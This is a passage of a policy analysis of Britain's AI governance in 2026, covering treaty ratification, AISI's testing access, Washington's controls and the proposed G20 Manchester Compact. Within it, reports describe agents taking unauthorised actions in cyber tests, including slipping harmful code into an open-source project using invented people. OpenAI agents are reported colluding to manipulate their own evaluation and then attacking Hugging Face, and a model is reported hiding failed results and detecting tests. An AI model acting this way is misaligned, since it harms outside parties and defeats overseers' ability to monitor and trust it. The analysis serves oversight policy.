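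Britain's part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty is hard to separate from everyone else's. All 46 members of the Council took part, along with the United States, Canada, Japan and others, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI safety treaty for signatures*. The clearest British contribution came from the Alan Turing Institute, which helped to develop HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024.

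An organisation using HUDERIA first looks at what a system is for and where it could cause harm, then consults the people the system may affect. It judges how serious and how likely each harm is, how many people it would reach and whether it could be undone. It then plans how to prevent the harm or compensate for it, and repeats the process as the system changes. Governments do not have to use the method, but it gives them a practical way to carry out the convention's rules on risk. It is good evidence of British expertise, though it came from a research institute rather than from ministers.

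The Dutch register shows no British ratification. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU, UK and US sign international treaty addressing risks of AI* (2024). The EU is not a member state, so at least three members still have to ratify, and Britain could be the first.

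Ministers have not convincingly explained the delay in ratifying the convention. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Clement-Jones reminded the Lords in June 2026 that the government had said "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. Baroness Lloyd suggested in reply that the convention requires little. If so, Britain could ratify it easily; otherwise, the government should be able to say which existing laws need strengthening.

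### Would a British law do more harm than good?

Reynolds's main objection to a law is that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. The worry is reasonable because most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British courts, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. A company facing an expensive test might launch its model in Britain last or not at all.

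Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. Whether companies would accept those terms depends on what they are. A compulsory test could delay a launch, but a duty to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers would not. The biggest developers already have to report serious incidents in the EU, so a similar British rule would add little to their costs. The risk of losing access is therefore a better argument against requiring licences for models than against requiring companies to report incidents. Britain also lost early access in September 2026 even though it had passed no law for companies to object to.

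Open-weight models are a problem for both sides. A British law could not stop people downloading a dangerous model from abroad, which is one reason Narayan says the country cannot be "an isolated island". But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download will not withhold it from Britain to avoid a reporting duty.

Supporters of the voluntary system can also argue that it works, since OpenAI fixed the flaws AISI found in GPT-5. A company that expects a fine may be less willing to let testers look for problems, which is why the Tony Blair Institute opposed making AISI a regulator. However, Parliament could give the legal powers to a separate body and leave AISI to provide the science. Companies might still be wary of sharing information that could reach the regulator, but AISI itself could not punish them.

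Narayan defended the emphasis on institutions in his October speech by recalling the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. His example also shows that inspectors need legal powers as well as expertise. The Factory Act of 1833 gave the new inspectors the right to enter a mill and question the people in it, while AISI's experts cannot enter an AI company without an invitation.

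A third objection is that laws go out of date quickly. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of an act of Parliament, and the Tony Blair Institute recommended leaving risk thresholds, test methods and reporting formats to expert bodies that can update them. The objection is weaker as a case against any act at all, since a duty to report serious incidents would still make sense when the models change.

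Advice against regulation can become outdated just as quickly. In September 2024 the same paper said that frontier models posed only limited cyber and biological risks, so strict rules were not yet justified on those grounds. In November 2026 Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

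Britain's lack of a frontier AI law does not disqualify it from asking other countries for rules. Governments often agree on a treaty first and legislate afterwards, and both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration when Britain had no such law. Reynolds also has a point that rules are useless if there is nobody to apply them to. An international agreement would cover far more developers than a British act.

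But other governments need reason to believe that Britain would carry out what it proposed. The unratified convention gives them grounds for doubt, and so do mixed messages from London. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, and within days Reynolds said it should not be a legal duty. A short British act on incident reporting could help reassure other governments. It would have to settle what counts as a serious incident, how soon a company must report it and who may see the report. Other countries could then copy or improve these rules.

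## How far does Britain's role depend on Washington and the AI companies?

Britain depends on the United States and AI companies for early access to new models, the part of AISI's work that few other governments can match. In September 2026 AISI lost some of that access at the White House's request. It regained the access in October, reportedly after a British minister lobbied for it. Britain's researchers and its independence from both AI superpowers give it some leverage, but not enough to insist on access.

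### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

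British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers who had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the order also affected defence, because drones and cyber-security systems now use the most capable models. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Donald Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

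The US controls were probably not aimed at Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* says American officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the risk. *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) says the US government had lifted the controls by 3 July. Washington made no special arrangement for Britain, so Starmer's lobbying had no visible effect.

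AISI had tested both models before their release. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had found ways round their safeguards and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the government had advised British companies on how to protect themselves. If the peer was right, British scientists knew about weaknesses before the launch and could only give advice, while the American government took both models off the market in an evening.

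The White House went on to influence companies without formal orders. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" but planned a limited release anyway. By August the government was deciding which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that it also told companies it would not publish its framework for reviewing new models. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the framework says about testing by allies.

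### The dispute over AISI's access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version for approved researchers in cyber-security and biology. The company said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model for now, and that it was working with the American government to include foreign partners. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

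Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

When Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it was not obvious that the White House was involved. AISI had just tested OpenAI's new Astra model, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. It had also tested Mythos 5, even though that model, like Mythos 5.1, was available only to selected American organisations. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) asks why Mythos 5.1 was different.

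Anthropic may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of an accident in AISI's own cyber tests that summer. Ticong reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was involved in all but two of them. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, but it has not said that the accident was why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

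On 22 September, the day Andy Burnham met Trump at the UN, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior American official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, that the developers were "American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

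The White House never announced the request, but an unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, but Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. There is less evidence about OpenAI's response. It had given AISI access to Astra three weeks earlier. Kelly links the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed which models it covered.

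The American reason makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed the flaws in their own software, and the US government wanted to fix its own first. But once the company has put the model on general sale, criminals can use it too, so keeping it from AISI does little for American security. Testing new models at the same time would serve both governments better.

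The White House's change of position, like the request, became public through the press, when the Telegraph reported it on 11 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

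Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, since Mythos 5.1 came out almost six weeks before the reported reversal.

Butcher calls the return of access "a big win for the UK". It was a better result than Starmer got in June, perhaps because Narayan asked only for one government laboratory to test a model, a much smaller concession than letting every British company use it. Narayan still called for tougher regulation in a speech the next day. But the access was a favour that the White House could withdraw again, which may make ministers more cautious. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the risk of losing access as a reason not to pass an AI law.

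### What leverage does Britain have?

Ritchie and colleagues argued in 2025 that Britain has limited leverage abroad because it lacks America's hold on AI companies, the European Union's market power and China's economic weight. Events in 2026 support the first reason especially well. The Commerce Department removed two models from sale worldwide with one letter, and AISI lost access to others after only a request.

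Ritchie and colleagues also count expertise in building and governing AI among Britain's strengths. The best-known example is DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. It gives Britain skilled researchers and close contact with a leading developer, but not control over its models. The Telegraph included Google DeepMind in its list of companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. Earlier reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google ever withheld anything. But if the list is right, Britain needed American permission to test models from a London laboratory. Britain also lost a well-placed contact when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's British co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive that summer, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

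Britain also depends on foreign companies for computing power. It hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the rest. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in British data centres could become unusable if these companies or their governments restricted access.

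AISI's staff give Britain more leverage, because developers benefit from their work. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had worked with its models at several stages of development, and that it had changed its defences because of what they found. A company that stops working with AISI loses that help. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). By September, companies no longer worked with AISI on every new model before releasing it. They have a stronger reason to avoid angering their own government than to keep AISI's help.

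Anthropic had already lost two models to an American order in June, and the Pentagon had cut ties with it earlier in the year. It had particular reason to be careful, which may explain why it withheld a model in the same week that OpenAI submitted one.

Britain could also gain influence as an honest broker between the United States and China. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well suited to this because neither AI superpower created it. At the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable* in December 2025, participants discussed research on how Britain might help defuse an AI crisis between the two countries. They thought the British government would first need more expertise on China.

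The access dispute makes this role harder. Chinese officials may doubt that AISI is independent if it can examine American models only when Washington agrees. But China has its own experts and does not need Britain for a neutral opinion on Chinese models. Britain can offer early knowledge of American models, so it is most useful as a broker when it is on good terms with Washington. Both superpowers would have to consent to any G20 agreement on AI in any case.

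### Agreements and jobs with AI companies

The government has tried to secure developers' co-operation through written agreements. Its memorandum with Anthropic, signed in February 2025, covers the use of Claude in public services, research with AISI, data on how AI affects jobs, and support for British start-ups. But the memorandum is not binding, as ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) notes, and it did not stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos 5.1 nineteen months later.

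The memorandum also combines two relationships that can conflict, because the government may want to buy Anthropic's products while AISI has to look for faults in them. A department that relied on Claude might not welcome a damaging test result. AISI does not seem to have been lenient with the company, since it openly reported Mythos 5's part in the accident that summer. Still, the more public services depend on one developer, the more a minister has to lose from a quarrel with it.

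Two of the people most closely involved in the Bletchley summit have since taken jobs at Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who hosted it as prime minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted jobs for former ministers, found no sign that Anthropic was rewarding Sunak for anything he had done in office. Apart from any contact at large events, he had met the company only once, with several AI executives in May 2023.

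But ACOBA saw "a reasonable concern" that people would think Sunak was giving Anthropic unfair access to the government and influence over it, especially during a debate about regulating AI. It told him not to lobby the government or start contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, and not to advise on British government contracts. He was to advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

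Sunak replied that the job was like working in an internal think tank, that he would not advise on British policy, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. He said Anthropic wanted him for his background in finance and technology and his understanding of world affairs, not his time in office. Anthropic accepted ACOBA's conditions and said other staff would deal with the government.

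The restrictions lasted for two years after Sunak left office, so they ended in July 2026, two months before the access dispute. ACOBA's ban on using privileged information has no end date, and a separate parliamentary rule bars MPs from lobbying for pay.

Matt Clifford's appointment at Anthropic raises a more immediate problem. He helped prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he accepted what Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called a "global lobbying role" at the company. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

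Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her House of Commons letter to Narayan of 4 September. Clifford might learn commercially valuable information from companies and researchers seeking ARIA's money, some of whom could be Anthropic's competitors. She asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to let him keep both posts, and how it would stop such information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions. Onwurah wanted an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

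The appointments have given Anthropic advisers who know how the British government works, without giving Britain reliable influence over the company. Anthropic had already hired Sunak when it left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, and Clifford's appointment was public within days of the launch. Neither appointment proves that Anthropic has shaped British policy, and people with experience of both government and industry can help each understand the other.

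### Could Britain become less dependent?

The June order strengthened the case for what ministers call sovereign AI. In the Lords debate of 16 June, the minister said the government was investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in AI hardware. She wanted Britain to develop technologies that "no one else can do without", so that it would have something to bargain with, but she did not promise that it would build everything itself. The plan could work if American companies came to rely on British chips, but many of the firms she hopes will make them are still start-ups.

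Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued in the same debate that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions. Such a model might keep some public services running if Washington cut off access again. But it would not help AISI examine the most powerful American models, which worry Burnham most.

The Oxford researchers suggest a larger project, in which Britain would control the computing power it needs for critical public functions and develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They would model the partnership on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The partners would have to agree on who pays, where to put the computers and who can use the results, and they would start well behind the American companies. If they succeeded, AISI would have at least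 one frontier model it could test without asking Washington.

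## Can Britain win a G20 agreement on human control of AI?

Britain has a fair chance of getting G20 leaders to say that humans should keep control of AI, because many of their governments have already signed declarations that come close to saying so. It is much less likely to get an agreement that lets outsiders check what AI companies are doing. That would need the consent of China and of the United States, which rejects global control of AI, and nobody has yet shown how to do the checking.

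### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's plan was still general when he presented it at the UN on 22 September 2026. He said the G20 would work on AI safety standards during Britain's presidency, according to CINA Radio's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). The next day the government announced that G20 leaders would meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

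Two months later the government was still withholding the details. On 27 November the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins in a written parliamentary answer that Britain would publish its G20 priorities after the group's summit in Miami. He said Britain wanted to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth".

Burnham announced his proposals before the Miami summit. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind. The next day he received a letter from AISI about AI systems that help to build other AI systems. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee of senior MPs to treat that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to Byrne's transcript. He then set out four guardrails for a Manchester Compact. AISI's warning probably brought the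 announcement forward. A cyber-attack the week before may have done so too. It had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham thought AI tools had made it possible.

Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before leaders met in Miami on 14 and 15 December. That gives other governments two weeks at most to study them, which is enough time to start discussing the standards but not to reach an agreement.

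### What AISI told the prime minister

AISI's directors wrote the four-page letter, which the government published the day after it arrived (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told Burnham that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, which is speeding up development. If AI could do the whole job without people, researchers would call that recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months".

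The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains how the process works. AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. Dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, could then arrive before anyone has measured them or built defences. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the next, so a fault in one model could affect its successors.

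Much of the evidence on speed comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). OpenAI reported that agents do nearly six eight-hour days of work for each day worked by the researcher directing them, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter. At the start of the year the figure was half a day. Without human help, the agents finish almost half of their research tasks that last several hours.

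These figures show rapid change, but they measure different things, and neither shows how much faster the models are improving. The evaluator METR came closer to measuring that using internal data from Anthropic. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) says METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that research done by AI accounted for most of the increase.

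AISI's tests also show that AI progress is speeding up. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months in earlier tests and in under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

The evidence about oversight is more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of their work, and people look at about 50. Companies therefore rely on AI to watch AI. When AISI asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models, to review another model's behaviour, Astra missed 19% of known safety violations. When AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning, which should have made the job easier, Astra missed 51%.

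Astra also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of test runs it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so governments can learn less from a good test result than they might think.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They were also highly uncertain whether AI would ever improve itself without any human involvement, and AISI's primer acknowledges that progress could slow. De Zoete and Burnikell were firmer in saying that there are currently "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers intend.

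### The four guardrails

Burnham's guardrails cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The table shows the nearest promises in three earlier texts, all of them voluntary.

| Guardrail | Bletchley Declaration (governments, 2023) | Seoul commitments (companies, 2024) | Hiroshima code (G7 guidance for companies, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Governments recognised "unintended issues of control" as a source of serious risk | Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below their own thresholds | Developers should assess the risk of models copying themselves or training other models |
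| Openness about risks | Governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to share sensitive details with their home governments "as appropriate" | Developers should report publicly on what their systems can do and work towards sharing information about incidents |
| Independent checks | Governments supported safety testing and more public expertise | Companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Developers should combine their own tests with independent ones |
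| Public benefit | Governments agreed that AI should be safe and human-centric "for the good of all" | Companies promised to use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges | Developers should give priority to problems such as climate change, health and education |

The control guardrail is the most ambitious. In the version published by the Prime Minister's Office, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. At Bletchley, governments only recognised loss of control as a danger. In 2023 the G7 identified a risk from models that train other models, so the subject is not new to its members, but they left each developer to decide how to respond.

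Taken literally, this guardrail requires human control at all times, but AISI says nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will always act as its developers intend. If so, a government that promised such control would have to stop some models or break its promise. Governments will probably choose a looser meaning, such as being able to shut a system down. That would still be useful, but it is close to what OECD members agreed in 2024, and it would not help when nobody notices an agent's mistakes in time.

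A stronger text would specify what people must do themselves. It could require a person to approve each major training run, or limit how much research agents may do before someone reviews it. Anthropic has moved in this direction. White told Liam Byrne's committee that Amodei wants legislation to include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement so that people stay involved in AI development. Burnham's guardrail does not yet include such a limit.

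On openness, Burnham wants developers to tell governments and the public about risks and to report incidents quickly. The demand for quick reporting would be the main addition to the earlier texts. But companies can only report incidents they have noticed. During the July incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. ai-monitor reports that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it about the break-in. A reporting rule would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their AI systems, including inside the company.

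Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing their risks. This would be the biggest practical change, because the Seoul commitments left independent checks to the companies' discretion. It also goes further than testing a finished model, because an expert would need to see how the company supervises its agents and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. So far Burnham has only offered companies AISI's help with evaluations and asked them to be transparent.

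Every government wants AI to help science and medicine, so that part of the public benefit guardrail looks the easiest to accept. But Burnham also wants to keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which is hard to combine with open-weight models. Several of the best open models are Chinese, and many countries like them because they are cheap and no foreign government can switch them off. If Britain turned the second part of the guardrail into a rule, it would probably meet more resistance than it would over human control.

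### How the G20 reaches agreement

G20 leaders leave most of the negotiation to personal representatives, known as sherpas, who work on a common text for months before the summit. The country chairing the G20 writes the drafts and decides which meetings to hold, so it can keep a subject on the agenda of ministerial meetings all year. But any member can reject a sentence, and no court or inspector enforces what members agree.

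The G20 has sometimes acted without consensus. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the meeting adopted a declaration over its objections. Britain could in theory seek a declaration on frontier AI without American support in Manchester, but this would leave out the government with the most power over the leading developers. Britain also relies on that government's goodwill for AISI's access to the developers' models.

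Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, which holds it in 2026. On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers issued a statement that stressed national sovereignty. That emphasis is partly compatible with Burnham's position, since he also says that elected governments should decide the future of AI. A government can promise to keep AI under human control within its own borders without giving up any sovereignty. Letting foreign experts into a national AI company is much harder to reconcile with sovereignty, and a member that dislikes independent checks can now cite the G20 statement to argue against them.

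Britain also inherits the G20's voluntary AI principles of 2019, which the United States, China, India and Russia have all accepted. But the problems AISI describes have become worse in the seven years since.

### What the main members want

Donald Trump's rejection in September of any global scheme to control AI is the largest obstacle to an agreement. The American government has shown some concern about the risks by restricting new models itself, but it objects to other countries or international bodies having a say. It might therefore accept a principle of human control that each government applies for itself, especially if American companies support the principle. It would be far less likely to accept common standards that a foreign institute helps to enforce.

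China is more likely to join a general agreement than a specific one. It signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the Seoul ministers' statement on thresholds for severe risk. Senior Chinese officials have called for measures to prevent the loss of human control, so they should be able to accept Burnham's central principle. They might object to the independent checks, because they know that AISI works closely with American agencies and needs American permission to see some models. China also has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and may not want to help a British one succeed.

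The two countries have already agreed on human control in one specific area. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was clear, but both sides gave up nothing by making it, since neither had wanted to hand that decision to a machine. A limit on using AI to build AI would be different, because developers in both countries expect to gain from doing more of it.

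The European Union should be Britain's most willing partner. It is a G20 member, alongside France, Germany and Italy, and its AI Act already provides for incident reports and official evaluations. European governments would readily accept Burnham's guardrails on openness and checks. But they may ask why Britain wants the G20 to agree on duties that it has not made law at home. Burnham has decided to seek international agreement before passing a British act, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

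India put access and development first at its summit in New Delhi. Few Indian companies build frontier models, so rules on human control would place little burden on India but bring it little direct benefit. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in a similar position. Britain could offer them AISI's expertise, as Burnham has promised, and a role in writing the tests. It would probably also need to offer help with computing power or skills, which most developing countries care about more.

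Russia and Saudi Arabia also have to agree. Russia could block a text for reasons unrelated to AI, such as its relations with Britain.

### The Paris Call and other routes

France is also collecting signatures. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

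The Paris Call overlaps with two of Burnham's guardrails, openness and independent checks, but the Prime Minister's Office did not mention the call when announcing the Manchester Compact three weeks later. The call's advantage is that it includes companies, which can start testing and sharing alerts without waiting for a treaty, while the G20's is that it includes the United States and China. If the two efforts define a serious incident differently, companies will have two sets of forms to fill in and may complete neither properly. Britain could avoid this by basing its first draft on the French definitions where they exist.

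Heads of state also called for human control in September, in a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded that governments must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). Burnham's principle is popular among governments, as Norway and Finland's initiative also showed, but most of the governments that support it have no frontier developer to control.

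Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is considering a global convention and has asked for evidence on what it should contain. Unlike a G20 declaration, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. It could also set up a permanent body to collect reports and arrange inspections. António Guterres wants a framework with independent oversight by late 2027, so a convention might also have support at the UN.

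The objection to a convention is that it would take too long. The Council of Europe's AI convention has not come into force after two years, although it asks much less of frontier developers than a convention on human control would. METR's finding means that a great deal could change during negotiations. But G20 leaders could partly avoid the choice between a compact and a convention by agreeing on principles in Manchester and asking officials to start work on a treaty, as governments have often done with other dangerous technologies.

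If the United States or China refuses, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea could still agree to share incident reports, accept each other's tests and buy AI for public services only from companies that allow independent checks. American developers would not want to lose the coalition's combined market, so it could make companies more open about the models they sell.

It would have much less effect on the danger described in AISI's letter. As ai-monitor points out, companies use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, and may never sell some. A rule that applies when a model goes on sale comes too late if the company has already used that model to build the next one. Only a government with authority over the company's laboratories can make rules for internal use, and most of the important laboratories are in the United States and China. The consent of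 those two governments therefore matters more for human control than for most other parts of AI policy.

A coalition could still prepare the way for the United States and China. It could try out common rules on incidents and checks, correct the mistakes, and have the rules ready if an accident changed either government's mind. It would have to keep membership open to both countries and avoid presenting its rules as a way of holding either back.

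### What verification would need

Governments would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic reports the share of research that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how much work agents do for each researcher, and nobody can convert one figure into the other. G20 members could agree on a few common measures, such as the amount of research that agents do without review, how often monitors raise an alarm and how many of those alarms a person examines. AISI could propose them in the standards it has promised to publish before the Miami summit.

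Inspectors would then need access inside the companies, as METR had at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR see internal data but removed confidential details from the published report. When Byrne asked why, White replied on 4 December that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the details to the committee either, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

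Anthropic's reason is serious. The information that would best show how AI is speeding up research at one company might also show a rival how to do the same. If a company will not share it with a committee of the British Parliament, the American government is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors see it, and the Chinese government will be just as reluctant to share such information about its own companies.

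AI inspections could borrow some of their methods from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors can visit private chemical plants, and the owners may cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to the treaty. AI inspectors could similarly check a company's monitoring records and approval procedures without seeing its model weights or research plans. But a chemical plant is hard to hide and its products leave traces, whereas a company could move an AI experiment to another data centre. Inspectors would probably also need to know where large numbers of AI chips are and how they are being used.

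They would also need better tests. Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, which suggests that inspectors cannot rely on watching a model during a visit. Records of the model's ordinary work would be harder for it to stage, but there are far too many for people to read, and AI monitors, which could help, miss a lot.

With so much unsolved, foreign inspections are not a realistic aim for Manchester. A more modest first step would be for each G20 government to appoint its own inspectors, who would all use the same measures and publish the results. The United States and China could both accept this without letting foreigners into their laboratories. Each would have to trust some of the other's figures, and a government could lie. But if a company's published figures showed almost no human review, and it then had a serious accident, other governments would at least know what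 to ask the company to change.
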